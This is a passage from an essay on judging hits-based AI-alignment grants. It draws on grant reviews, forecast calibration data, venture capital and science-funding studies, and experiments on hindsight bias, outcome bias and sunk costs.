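A safe grant that would certainly prevent 300 deaths is better, although the raw estimates point the other way.

A hits-based funder can fairly reply that the bell curve in this example makes a project that prevents 500 deaths almost impossible, while hits-based giving assumes that rare projects are enormously better than the average. If that assumption is true, the formula discounts very high estimates too much. But the funder then needs some reason, apart from the estimate itself, to think that its field contains such projects.

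A set of grants that falls short of its forecasts therefore doesn't prove dishonesty or even poor research. Knowing about the effect and not correcting for it would be a mistake. Coefficient Giving makes the right kind of correction when it says that its models are probably too optimistic and that this favors lower-risk grants, though it doesn't quantify the correction.

### A review of 23 small grants

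Few people have checked what became of a whole set of speculative grants. Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) does this for two of the fund's rounds, including the one with the deconfusion grants. By then, every recipient had had at least two years to produce something.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
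| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too little information to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | $803,650 |

He quickly searched Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and the discussion site LessWrong for each grantee and drew what conclusions he could, mostly without contacting them. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He showed the individual verdicts to some of the fund's managers but did not publish them, partly because a mistaken verdict could hurt a researcher who had taken a reasonable risk.

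Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. He found this disappointing at first, then suggested it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. The top two rows hold 48% of the grants and about 40% of the money. The success rate by number would be 48% if all six grants with very little information had failed, and 74% if they had all succeeded. That gap matters because a lack of visible results was a poor sign of failure. When Sempere followed up with some of the quiet grantees, he found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

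None of these figures is a hit rate. A grant in the second row met somebody's expectations, which may have been modest. The average grant in the review was about $35,000, so for one grant in ten to justify all ten, it has to do as much good as $350,000 spent elsewhere. A project can easily meet expectations while doing much less good than that.

The two verdicts Sempere published in full show the difference. The fund gave $50,000 to a community center in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organizer said the money kept it open until 2020, when it became self-supporting. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but noted that the case for its impact looked much the same as it had three years earlier. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the next two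 years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected. It could be a hit if the videos led people to become researchers or donors, which Sempere considered uncertain and hard to measure.

He observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. A fund could still use this to choose grantees, though it would turn down some unproven people who might have produced the largest hits.

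### What 743 forecasts reveal

The forecasts that staff attach to their grant write-ups give Open Philanthropy a larger body of evidence about its own judgment. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022, on causes from hen welfare to vaccine trials. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

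Prieto measured accuracy partly with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

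Open Philanthropy's staff had a Brier score of 0.217, slightly better than chance. A forecaster would score about the same if they could only sort events into two equal groups, one in which 68% happened and one in which 32% did, and gave those percentages as their forecasts. Untrained volunteers in their first year of a well-known forecasting tournament scored 0.21, though on very different questions.

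The staff did better on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Their worst result was on the eight forecasts above 90%, where the events happened only slightly more than half the time. Eight is a small sample, but if each event had really been 95% likely, three or more misses would occur less than 1% of the time. One reader noticed smaller signs of overconfidence at both ends of the scale, and Prieto agreed after further checks that there was some evidence of overconfidence overall.

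Events with an average forecast of 6% happened 12% of the time. Hits-based giving bets mostly on outcomes in this low range, but the result doesn't show that staff underestimate the chance of a breakthrough, because an unlikely event in a grant file may just as well be a hiring delay.

The forecasts have other weaknesses as evidence. Staff usually scored their own forecasts, so they could unintentionally choose easy questions or read unclear results in their own favor. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, often because staff were waiting to see whether they would renew the grant, and these may differ from the scored ones. Staff typically spent seconds or minutes on each forecast, which Prieto suggests is a likely reason they were much better at calibration than at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

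The forecasts mostly leave out value. Typical examples gave the odds that a grantee would open offices in two more European countries, hire a communications person, or impress a trusted expert within two years. One gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, which was partly a forecast of its own behavior. A funder could predict all of these events perfectly without ever funding a hit. Only 13% of the forecasts had horizons of four years or more.

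A guide that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the staff gives the best defense of making predictions about grants. He argued that a funder may never know whether its grant caused a success, but it can at least check whether the things it predicted happened about as often as it said they would. This tests whether the staff are honest with themselves about odds. It would expose a careless funder who calls everything 90% likely, but not one who accurately predicts small steps toward something worthless.

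### Is hits-based giving better than picking at random?

In 2016, Wildeford, then writing as Peter Hurford, warned that with poor selection, hits-based giving could turn into "random giving," which would do about as well as the average project in its field. The average project in even a promising field might do less good than a proven global health charity. To meet this objection, a funder needs more hits, or larger ones, than a random funder, who would have some too.

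Wildeford's first idea was to take the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, add up their greatest successes, and divide by everything they spent. When a volunteer took on the project in March 2017, he and a colleague worked out a more detailed plan. The volunteer would rate the twenty largest funders of foreign aid by how hits-based they were, pick the five largest hits-based funders and the five largest of the others, and choose four big grants from each. Wildeford and his colleague would then rank the 40 grants without knowing who had funded them. They expected this to take 70 hours and raised the reward from $1,500 to $2,000.

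The project stopped in August for lack of data, so its question remains unanswered. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000. The design was also flawed because it drew only on each funder's ten largest grants, while proponents of hits-based giving claim that small early grants can matter most.

A funder could make a more promising comparison using its own rejected applications. The Long-Term Future Fund scores applicants and funds those above a threshold, so it could compare what applicants just below and just above the threshold went on to achieve. If both groups had achieved about the same after ten years, the fund's judgments between close candidates would be worth little. The fund would have to account for the effect of the grants, which should help recipients even if it had chosen them by lottery.

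### What venture capitalists and science funders know

Venture capital has the outcome data that philanthropy lacks. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American start-ups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. The 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns.

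This supports part of Karnofsky's analogy, because a small minority of bets does pay for many others. But the typical failure rate is well below the nine in ten that he was prepared to accept, so a philanthropist who loses nine bets in ten can't cite ordinary venture capital as proof that the strategy works.

The study also bears on Wildeford's worry. One successful firm gave the researchers the scores its partners had assigned to each company when they first invested. The scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns, accounting for about 1% of the variation, so the partners could barely predict which of their investments would succeed. But they had already rejected the companies they liked least, which may explain some of the firm's success. The firm could also put more money into companies that were doing well and abandon the rest. Kerr and colleagues regard this staged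 testing as central to venture capital.

Staged testing requires quick and fairly cheap signs of progress. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that investors had shifted toward start-ups whose prospects become clear early. Complex technologies, where first experiments cost more and reveal less, received a smaller share of investment. Much alignment research looks like the work these investors moved away from. That may be a good reason for philanthropists to fund it, but it makes the investors' record a weak guide to philanthropists' likely results.

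Alignment grants also have no sale price to judge them by. Two firms each invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and six years later one of them sold its stake for over $4 billion, so its investment was clearly a hit. Even in venture capital the record is incomplete, and Kerr and colleagues had to estimate the value of many companies that were sold quietly or went dormant. But they had enough real prices to check that their conclusions did not depend on those estimates.

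Science funding is a closer comparison, since research papers don't have a sale price either. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which funds people generously and tolerates early failure. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have more specific aims, last three to five years, and end at once if the agency doesn't renew them. According to MIT News, the economists followed 73 HHMI scientists, appointed between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. They compared the HHMI scientists with two groups of similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, of 393 and 92 people.

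The HHMI scientists wrote papers among the most cited in their fields at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and they also produced more flops. This is the best evidence from outside AI that the same funding policy can produce more hits and more failures, so a high failure rate alone isn't a sign of bad funding. The evidence isn't conclusive, because HHMI picks people it expects to make breakthroughs, and no comparison group can match them perfectly.

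The study needed more than a decade of results and a measure of success that most biologists would roughly accept. Alignment researchers cite each other's papers too, but a heavily cited alignment paper may do nothing to make AI safer. Some alignment projects are also meant to finish before very capable AI arrives, so an evaluation ten years later would come too late to improve the next round of grants.

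### Substitutes for a price

*When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) is the most ambitious recent attempt to put a value on alignment grants. It comes from Manifund, a charity that gives experts budgets to hand out as they see fit, which it calls regranting. Its example is a $143,000 grant from 2023, the first funding for Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

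Manifund treated this as if Timaeus were a start-up. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's money, or $32 million, and divided that by the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, Manifund's share would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting.

One hit can make up for all the other grants, so the form of the argument is sound. But the $160 million is what a funder is paying for research that Resolution has mostly yet to do. An investor can profit from someone else's optimism by selling shares, but the world gains nothing from a grantee's larger budget until the research helps. The 20% is also a guess. Manifund considers it conservative because about half the founding team came from Timaeus, but below about 14% the grant would no longer cover the $5.2 million.

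Manifund's own earlier review, *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), gives another reason for caution. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found other funding, and that the grant mainly let it start several months sooner. Several months of a good team's work may well be worth $143,000, but that is a much smaller return than a share in everything the team did afterwards.

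Richardson discussed three grants he admired and three he thought were poor fits for the program, and said he had low confidence in these views. His review is unusually useful because he mostly judges the decisions rather than the results. He would have approved a $9,000 grant for a survey of safety research even if he had known it would get less attention than the previous edition. He criticized a $200,000 grant to Epoch AI because confidentiality left outsiders with little to assess and the project might speed up AI capabilities. He also questioned a $250,000 grant that an expert made to a project of the expert's own organization. However, none of the six was a long shot that came to nothing, and a hits-based program should have many of those.

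While raising money for its next round, Manifund argued that a handful of successes is enough to show that a hits-based program is worthwhile. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists several, including early money for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and for the founder of Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare. These look like good grants. But the optimizer's curse also applies when picking the best results from a long list in retrospect, since some of the grants that look best will have been overestimated. Manifund publishes all its regrants, so a skeptic could count the others.

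The writer Scott Alexander reviewed a more mixed set of grants in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* in 2025. He had given away about $3 million in two rounds, some of it for AI safety. About a fifth of the grants had gone to start-ups. These were worth around $50 million, so an investor with a typical 5% stake would hold $2.5 million. If the charitable projects that received the rest did equally well, they would be "worth" another $10 million. Alexander called this a sanity check, not a real number, and noted that much of the value came from one company.

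He was least sure about science. Many researchers could show him published papers, but he found it hard to tell whether anything useful had changed. When he had liked an idea but couldn't see how it would pay off beyond an interesting first result, his worry proved correct in almost every case, which supports writing doubts down. A larger funder could check this properly by comparing the doubts in its old files with what happened.

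Manifund had hoped to create real prices through impact markets, in which investors back charitable projects early and a large donor later pays for the ones that worked. In *What happened to impact markets?*, one of Manifund's founders reports that small trials didn't prove the idea, because they took too much effort for the sums involved. Manifund still believes in the idea at a larger scale. Even a working market would give somebody a strong reason to measure alignment work but no method for doing it, since the market would depend on the large donor already being able to recognize a success.

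### Sixty grants that somebody could score

Grants from the Alignment Project, an international fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, would be good for a proper test. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, and chose 60. The winners work in fields as different as economics, learning theory and cognitive science, so their projects are less likely than the deconfusion grants to all fail for the same reason.

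Sixty grants are also usually enough to distinguish a 10% hit rate from a 2% one. If the grants are independent and each has a 10% chance of becoming a hit, at least four will succeed 86% of the time. If each has a 2% chance, that will happen only 3% of the time. The 41 shortlisted projects that did not receive grants could serve as a comparison group, although some will find money elsewhere.

The institute would have to decide soon what counts as a hit, before anyone knows which grants did well, and record how likely its reviewers thought each grant was to become one. It should also have people who did not choose the grants score them. This may happen without any planning, because Geoffrey Irving and others from the team that ran the project have left to found Resolution. The scorers will be able to use that team's reasons for its choices only if the team wrote them down.

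## Experiments on hindsight and outcome bias

People who score old grants usually know how the grants turned out, which exposes them to hindsight bias and outcome bias. Suppose a funder had good reason to think a project had a 10% chance of becoming a hit, and the project failed. A judge with hindsight bias might believe the chance was never above 2%, while one with outcome bias might accept the 10% and still call the grant a poor decision because the project failed. A judge can make both mistakes and mark the grant down for each.

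Psychologists test for hindsight bias by asking people who know the result and people who don't to estimate the same odds. To test for outcome bias, they tell everyone the odds and vary only the result.

### How knowing the result changes the odds

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; a reprint of a 1975 paper) reported the experiments that established hindsight bias. Students in Israel read about 150 words describing an unfamiliar event with four possible endings. One group estimated the probability of each ending without knowing which had happened. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence stating one of the endings as fact. The stated ending was different for each of these four groups, so three of them received a false one.

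One text described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who thought the British had won gave it 57.2%. Similarly, students who didn't know the result gave a Gurkha victory a 21.3% chance, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 38.4%. In all 24 comparisons across the events and groups, students rated the reported ending as more likely than students who didn't know the result did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

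The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The text mentioned that British officers learned caution only after severe setbacks. Students who believed the British had won considered this very relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won considered it much less relevant.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The reported ending still gained 9.2 points, not significantly less than in the first experiment.

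Attempts to repeat this second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of d = 0.60. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If the answers follow bell curves, a d of 0.60 means that a random member of the higher group will give a higher answer than a random member of the lower group about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

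The failed replication, a Brazilian study by Seda and colleagues (2025) titled *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, found no significant difference among 431 participants, and a d of only 0.12 when all comparisons were pooled. The atlas lists another failed replication, from 2024, but it may come from the same project because both studies also looked at depressive symptoms.

Hindsight bias is still probably real. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 papers on it and cites evidence from labor disputes and medical diagnoses. Chen's team also repeated a 1977 study of how people judge the results of scientific experiments, which is closer to judging a research grant. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the effect as d = 0.40, with 608 participants. The size of the bias seems to depend a lot on the task, so a grant's critics may be off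 by more or less than 10.8 points.

### What hindsight does to a long shot

Hits-based grants usually fail, and even a small increase in the perceived chance of failure can greatly reduce how much a grant seems to have been worth. Fischhoff calculated that learning how an event ended roughly doubled, on average, the odds people gave that ending. If a grant has a 90% chance of failing, the odds of failure are 9 to 1. Doubling them gives 18 to 1, which leaves about a 5% chance of a hit. If a hit would have prevented 5,000 deaths, the grant was worth 500 prevented deaths in expectation, but in hindsight it seems to have been worth about 260.

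The real distortion is probably smaller, because hindsight had less effect on estimates for endings people already expected than for surprising ones, and none of the endings in the experiment started above 44%. If the same pattern holds for grants, hindsight should mislead people most after a surprise. Learning that one of the most surprising endings had happened raised the odds people gave it by up to 3.5 times. At that rate, a hit with a real chance of 10% would seem to have had a 28% chance. Hindsight could also distort judgments about the failure of a very large grant if the funder had expected it to succeed.

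### How people rate a decision when they know the odds

Baron and Hershey left no uncertainty about the odds when they asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

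Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average after a success. They rated the success higher in 44% of the 140 pairs of ratings, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. They might have suspected that the physician knew more than the case described, which would have made the result fair evidence of how good the decision was. But they also rated decisions higher after a success when the patient, not the physician, had made the choice.

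The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Yet those seven had shown the bias as a group, and so had each of the four students who thought the results had not influenced them. In a later experiment, the researchers explicitly told participants that the physician had no further information and did not perform the operation. They analyzed only the answers of people who said outcomes were irrelevant. Those people still rated the decisions higher after a success and expected the successful physicians to be more competent in future.

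Another of their experiments closely resembles hits-based giving. They asked 40 students to rate other people's choices between a gamble and a safer option. A fair roulette wheel decided the gambles. One choice was between a certain $20 and a 10% chance of $200, which have the same expected value, like Karnofsky's two grants. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −30 to 30.

| Choice | Took the gamble and won | Took the gamble and lost | Took the sure sum when the gamble would have won | Took the sure sum when the gamble would have lost |
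|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $300, or $200 for certain | 7.5 | −6.5 | 9.3 | 15.1 |
| 50% chance of $200, or $100 for certain | 3.0 | −8.9 | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| 10% chance of $200, or $20 for certain | 2.1 | −4.2 | 8.7 | 14.6 |

Losing lowered the rating of the long shot by 6.3 points, about half as much as it lowered the rating of the even bet. This is somewhat encouraging for hits-based funders, but the researchers tested the gambles together and did not report whether the effect was significant for the long shot alone.

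The students also preferred the sure sum regardless of the outcome. They rated the person who took the long shot and won 2.1, and the person who turned down the same winning gamble 8.7. Preferring a certain $20 is a matter of taste when the money is one's own, but it is harder to justify when the prize is other people's lives. A judge who applies the same preference to a failed grant will mark it down for being risky, even before considering the result.

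The last two columns are relevant to grants that a funder turned down. Students thought less of a safe choice when the gamble would have paid off, although this effect was about half as large as the effect of actual results. A funder that rejects an applicant who later succeeds with someone else's money can likewise expect to be judged more harshly, even if the rejection was sensible.

### A much larger replication

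The original study of medical decisions was small, and each student saw both outcomes of the same decision. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The researchers had published their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand.

When the physician made the choice, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.36 (d = 1.10). When the patient made the choice, d was 0.77. The 1.81 rating is close to the point on the scale that means "correct, all things considered." The 0.45 rating is about halfway between the point where the decision and its opposite are equally good and the point where the decision is correct but the opposite is reasonable too.

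Participants who said that outcomes should not count also showed the bias (d = 0.64), but there were only 44 of them, and the plausible range is 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the other participants, unlike the Pennsylvania students, thought that outcomes should count. This makes it harder for a funder to defend a failed grant in public, because many readers may accept that the odds were good and still think the result matters more.

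Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither study included people who rated the operation without knowing the result. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from undeserved blame for failures and how much from undeserved praise for successes.

### Coaches who change a team after bad luck

Outside the laboratory, a good result often reflects skill as well as luck, so it is hard to show that anyone is overreacting to it. Close basketball games largely avoid this problem, because a team that loses by one point has usually played about as well as a team that wins by one. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) found that professional coaches change their strategy more often after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, even when their team had been expected to lose.

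*The Blame Game*, written for Behavioral Scientist by one of the study's economists, describes an analysis of more than 20,000 NBA basketball games. Teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had nearly identical records in the five games before and the five games after. Yet coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. BYU News' *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again* reports in rounder figures that coaches made changes a quarter of the time after narrow wins and a third of the time after narrow losses, which implies a larger increase.

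To isolate luck, the economists also looked at the opposing team's free throws, unguarded shots that a coach can do almost nothing to stop once the referee has awarded them. If the opponents made 80% of their roughly 25 free throws in a game instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. Betting markets could not predict which team would be luckier with these shots, so a coach had no reason to learn anything from them. The effect is small, but it is the best evidence here that experts respond to luck itself.

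The line-up changes led to about one extra loss per team each season, according to BYU News, and every coach in the data showed the bias. Some coaches may have known the changes were unwarranted and made them anyway to calm the owner or the fans. A program officer under pressure from a board could respond to a failed grant in the same way.

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) had already reported the same pattern among professional football coaches in a working paper. *Replication* (2023) confirmed it for the NBA and also found it in the top women's basketball league, college basketball and the National Football League, though it had weakened over time in some cases.

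Unlike the students, coaches resemble funders in that they are judging their own decisions. They know why they chose a line-up, so they don't need to infer their reasons from the score.

There is less evidence about people who evaluate others for a living. Baron and Hershey describe a study in which nurses read about poor work by other nurses, such as leaving a bed rail down. Whether the patient then fell out of bed affected how responsible the nurses held their colleague. But the nurses might also have inferred something about the patient's condition from the fall, and responsibility is not the same as decision quality. Aiyer and colleagues mention research closer to a donor's choice of grantmaker, in which investment results affected people's trust in financial agents even though chance had determined those results.

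### Doomed agendas and lucky funders

A good funder writes down many doubts about a grant, so when an alignment agenda fails, anyone can find one in the grant file that came true. The students who thought the British had won gave more weight to the facts that fitted a British victory, and a reader of the file is likely to do the same with the doubt that fits the failure. That doubt will look like a clear warning that the staff ignored, and the reader will overlook the doubts that came to nothing. A funder that records its doubts can therefore look worse than one that records none.

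Open Philanthropy's advisers recorded their doubts about MIRI in 2016, but a reader who has since watched deep learning succeed will find their warning about it more compelling than it could have been then. A fair assessment depends on how strong the warning looked at the time, next to everything else in the file.

Hits cause the opposite problem. In the card experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate who made two choices for them both. The classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary deck, winning both times in one version and losing both times in another.

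The loser had chosen better, because a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch and a red card is a reason to stay. But of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

A careless funder with one famous hit may benefit in the same way. The students could see every choice, yet most of those who changed their minds favored whoever had made more money. If donors do the same, they will give the lucky funder more to spend, and it will use its poor methods to make much larger grants.

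Failures also attract more scrutiny than hits. Baron and Hershey observe that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. A funder that writes post-mortems only for failed grants will find careless work only among its failures, and may conclude that carelessness caused them. It should review some of its hits in the same way.

### Which remedies work

Telling people to ignore the result barely reduced hindsight bias in Fischhoff's second experiment. In a third, students who knew the ending had to guess what others had said without knowing it, and the bias was still 8.7 points. These results are a reason for modesty about any exercise that relies on imagination, including asking how a failed grant would look if it had been a hit. Such an exercise may expose an inconsistent argument, but it won't let the judge assess the grant as if the result were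 still unknown.

The surest remedy is to withhold the result from reviewers. A funder could give outside reviewers a mixture of old grant files, each cut off at the date of the decision, and ask them to estimate the odds of success and rate the reasoning. The reviewers would lose any legitimate evidence the outcome provides about facts missing from the file. They would also recognize well-known grants, and anyone reviewing a file from 2016 would know how far deep learning has come since then. The method should work best for obscure grants, and soon after the decision.

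Showing judges a success and a failure together might reduce outcome bias. On the same seven-point scale, the outcome changed ratings of the physician by 0.90 points when each student saw both versions, and by 1.36 when each person in the replication saw only one. For the patient's decision, the figures were 0.25 and 0.86. Many students said they remembered their first rating and repeated it. But the two studies used different people, and the students saw the matching cases far apart, so Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing the effects too closely. A funder could still try this cheaply by pairing each failed grant with a hit that had looked about as promising, and asking reviewers what made one decision better than the other.

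Another approach is to draw attention to the decision-maker's reasons before asking people to judge the decision. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which emphasizing people's intentions reduced outcome bias. A grant evaluator could apply this by reading the original write-up before the final report.

Dated, written predictions correct faulty memories of what people forecast, though they help in a more limited way than their supporters often assume. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had actually given to events they believed had happened.

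Writing a prediction down may not make a result feel less obvious. *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, by Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, tested whether researchers who register their plans in advance are less prone to hindsight bias, and found no connection. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that among the 351 researchers in that study, all presenting posters at conferences, the correlation between registering a study and finding its results expected was −0.01. The presenters reported their own impressions, and those who registered their studies may have differed from the others to begin with. Staff who write forecasts may still judge old grants unfairly from memory, so someone needs to compare the forecasts with the results.

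### From students and coaches to grantmakers

None of these experiments or field studies tested grantmakers, so we can only guess how strongly either bias affects them. Hits-based funders may be less affected than the people studied, because they constantly discuss the difference between a good bet and a good result and expect most of their grants to fail. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias. But students who understood that outcomes shouldn't affect their judgments of decisions still let them do so, as did coaches with years of practice and a strong interest in winning.

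Grants also leave more room for error than the experiments did. The students knew that 8% of patients died, whereas an alignment grant's odds of success are a matter of opinion, and hindsight can change that opinion before outcome bias has any effect. Results take years to arrive and are often unclear, so a grantmaker gets far fewer chances than a coach to notice a mistake. A grantmaker's reputation may also depend on how a grant is judged, which gives staff a reason to see a failure as unforeseeable, while their critics have a reason to see it as obvious. Neither motive was present in the experiments, which concerned strangers' heart operations.

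A funder could easily measure the bias in its own field. It could take a few real but obscure grant files, add a final sentence saying that the project succeeded or failed, and assign the versions to grantmakers at random. A third group would read the files without an ending. Everyone would estimate the project's original odds of success and rate the decision to fund it. If the effect were as large as the smaller of the two effects in the online replication, the funder would need a little under 30 people per group to have about an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show whether grantmakers are too hard on failures, too easy on hits, or both.

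## Sunk costs, renewals and the decision to stop

Funders often have to judge an alignment grant long before anyone knows how it will turn out, because the grantee asks for more money. Money already spent is a sunk cost, so it is not a reason to renew the grant. The funder should renew only if it expects the next dollar to do more good on this grant than elsewhere.

### What the next million buys

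Suppose a funder has spent $4 million on a research program, and another $1 million would buy a 5% chance of a result worth $30 million. In millions of dollars, continuing is worth

0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

Spending another $1 million for a 5% chance of a $30 million return has an expected return of $1.5 million. The funder should therefore stop if the best other use of the money would return $2 million, and continue if it would return only $1.2 million. The $4 million already spent is irrelevant in both cases. It would be a mistake to continue in order to avoid wasting it, or to stop because a total of $5 million is too much to pay for a 5% chance of $30 million.

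A renewal can therefore be right even when the original grant was wrong. If the whole program was expected to cost 5 and had a 10% chance of success at the start, the funder committed to spending 5 for an expected value of 3. After 4 has been spent, the program may still be the best use of the last 1. The opposite case, a sound first grant that is no longer worth renewing, should be common in hits-based giving.

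A program uses up people's time as well as money, so even an inexpensive weak program can take up time that a better one needs. If its researchers would add another 0.5 by working somewhere else, stopping is worth 1.7 rather than 1.2, and the funder should stop after all. This matters more in 2026 than it did a few years ago, because Coefficient Giving has far more money for AI safety but says it is short of people to assess grants.

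### The plane that radar could not see

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running a company that had put $10 million into a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a faster and more economical plane that radar also could not detect. 41 of 48 students said they would spend the last 10% of the research money on finishing their own plane. When a different group was asked whether to spend the company's last $1 million of research money on starting such a plane after the rival's had appeared, only 10 of 60 said yes.

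The comparison is imperfect because $1 million finishes an expensive plane in one version and pays for an entire cheap plane in the other. Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with a $10 million plane and again got 10 out of 60, but that made starting cost ten times as much as finishing. Some students may have thought that a nearly complete project is cheap to finish, which is a sound reason to go on.

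Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, could not get a refund, and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of the 61, 33 chose the $100 trip. When Arkes and Blumer later asked three other groups the same question, about a third of each group chose the $100 trip. One of those groups was an economics class that had covered sunk costs that term, and it did no better than students who had never studied economics.

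The field evidence in the same paper is weaker. A university theater sold season tickets at randomly chosen prices. Buyers who paid the full $15 used 4.11 tickets on average in the first half of the season, compared with about 3.3 for those who got a $2 or $7 discount. That difference would not have been significant at the usual threshold under a two-sided test, and there was no significant difference in the second half.

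Arkes and Blumer think people continue mainly because they don't want to appear wasteful. They also draw on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses, in which a sure loss hurts disproportionately and someone who has already lost a lot barely notices a small further loss. Stopping makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves a small chance of success. Because a hits-based funder's strategy is to back long shots, it can easily mistake its reluctance to accept a loss for a principled willingness to take risks.

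### Does responsibility make it worse?

A 1976 experiment by Staw suggested that people persist most with failures they chose themselves. Participants played an executive. Some chose which of two product development programs should get an extra $10 million, while others read that somebody else had chosen. After seeing five years of results, they all divided another $20 million between the two programs. When the chosen program had kept losing money, participants who had picked it themselves gave it far more than those who had not.

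Later attempts to replicate this finding have produced weak results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021, Economics and Business Review) gave 365 people a Polish version of Staw's story. It made no difference who had made the first choice, and participants gave more money to whichever program was doing well. The FORRT replication atlas entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists that failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. In an economics experiment, *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people did react differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news meant a financial loss.

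The Polish replication left out a step that may matter. Staw had asked the responsible participants to justify their first choice briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped this because it was not part of the hypothesis and could have affected what people remembered. Grantmakers justify their choices in writing, often at length, so they are closer to Staw's participants than to the Polish ones. A written case for a grant is valuable evidence for anyone judging it later, but it may also make its author more reluctant to stop funding it.

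The broader sunk-cost effect has held up better than Staw's claim about responsibility. Results vary widely across 100 samples, but the average effect is d = 0.50, similar in size to the hindsight effects in successful replications. In decisions about whether to continue a project, the effect was larger when the investments were far apart in time, as grants usually are. But some experiments find the reverse. Białek and colleagues cite one by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed the sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories but the reverse in a task that measured their behavior.

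In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people worked to earn a lottery and were then offered a plainly better one in exchange. About 23% kept the worse lottery. Roughly a third of that effect came from people's tendency to overvalue whatever they own. Most people took the better lottery, so it would be unfair to attribute every renewal of a struggling grant to sunk cost bias.

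### Bankers and venture capitalists

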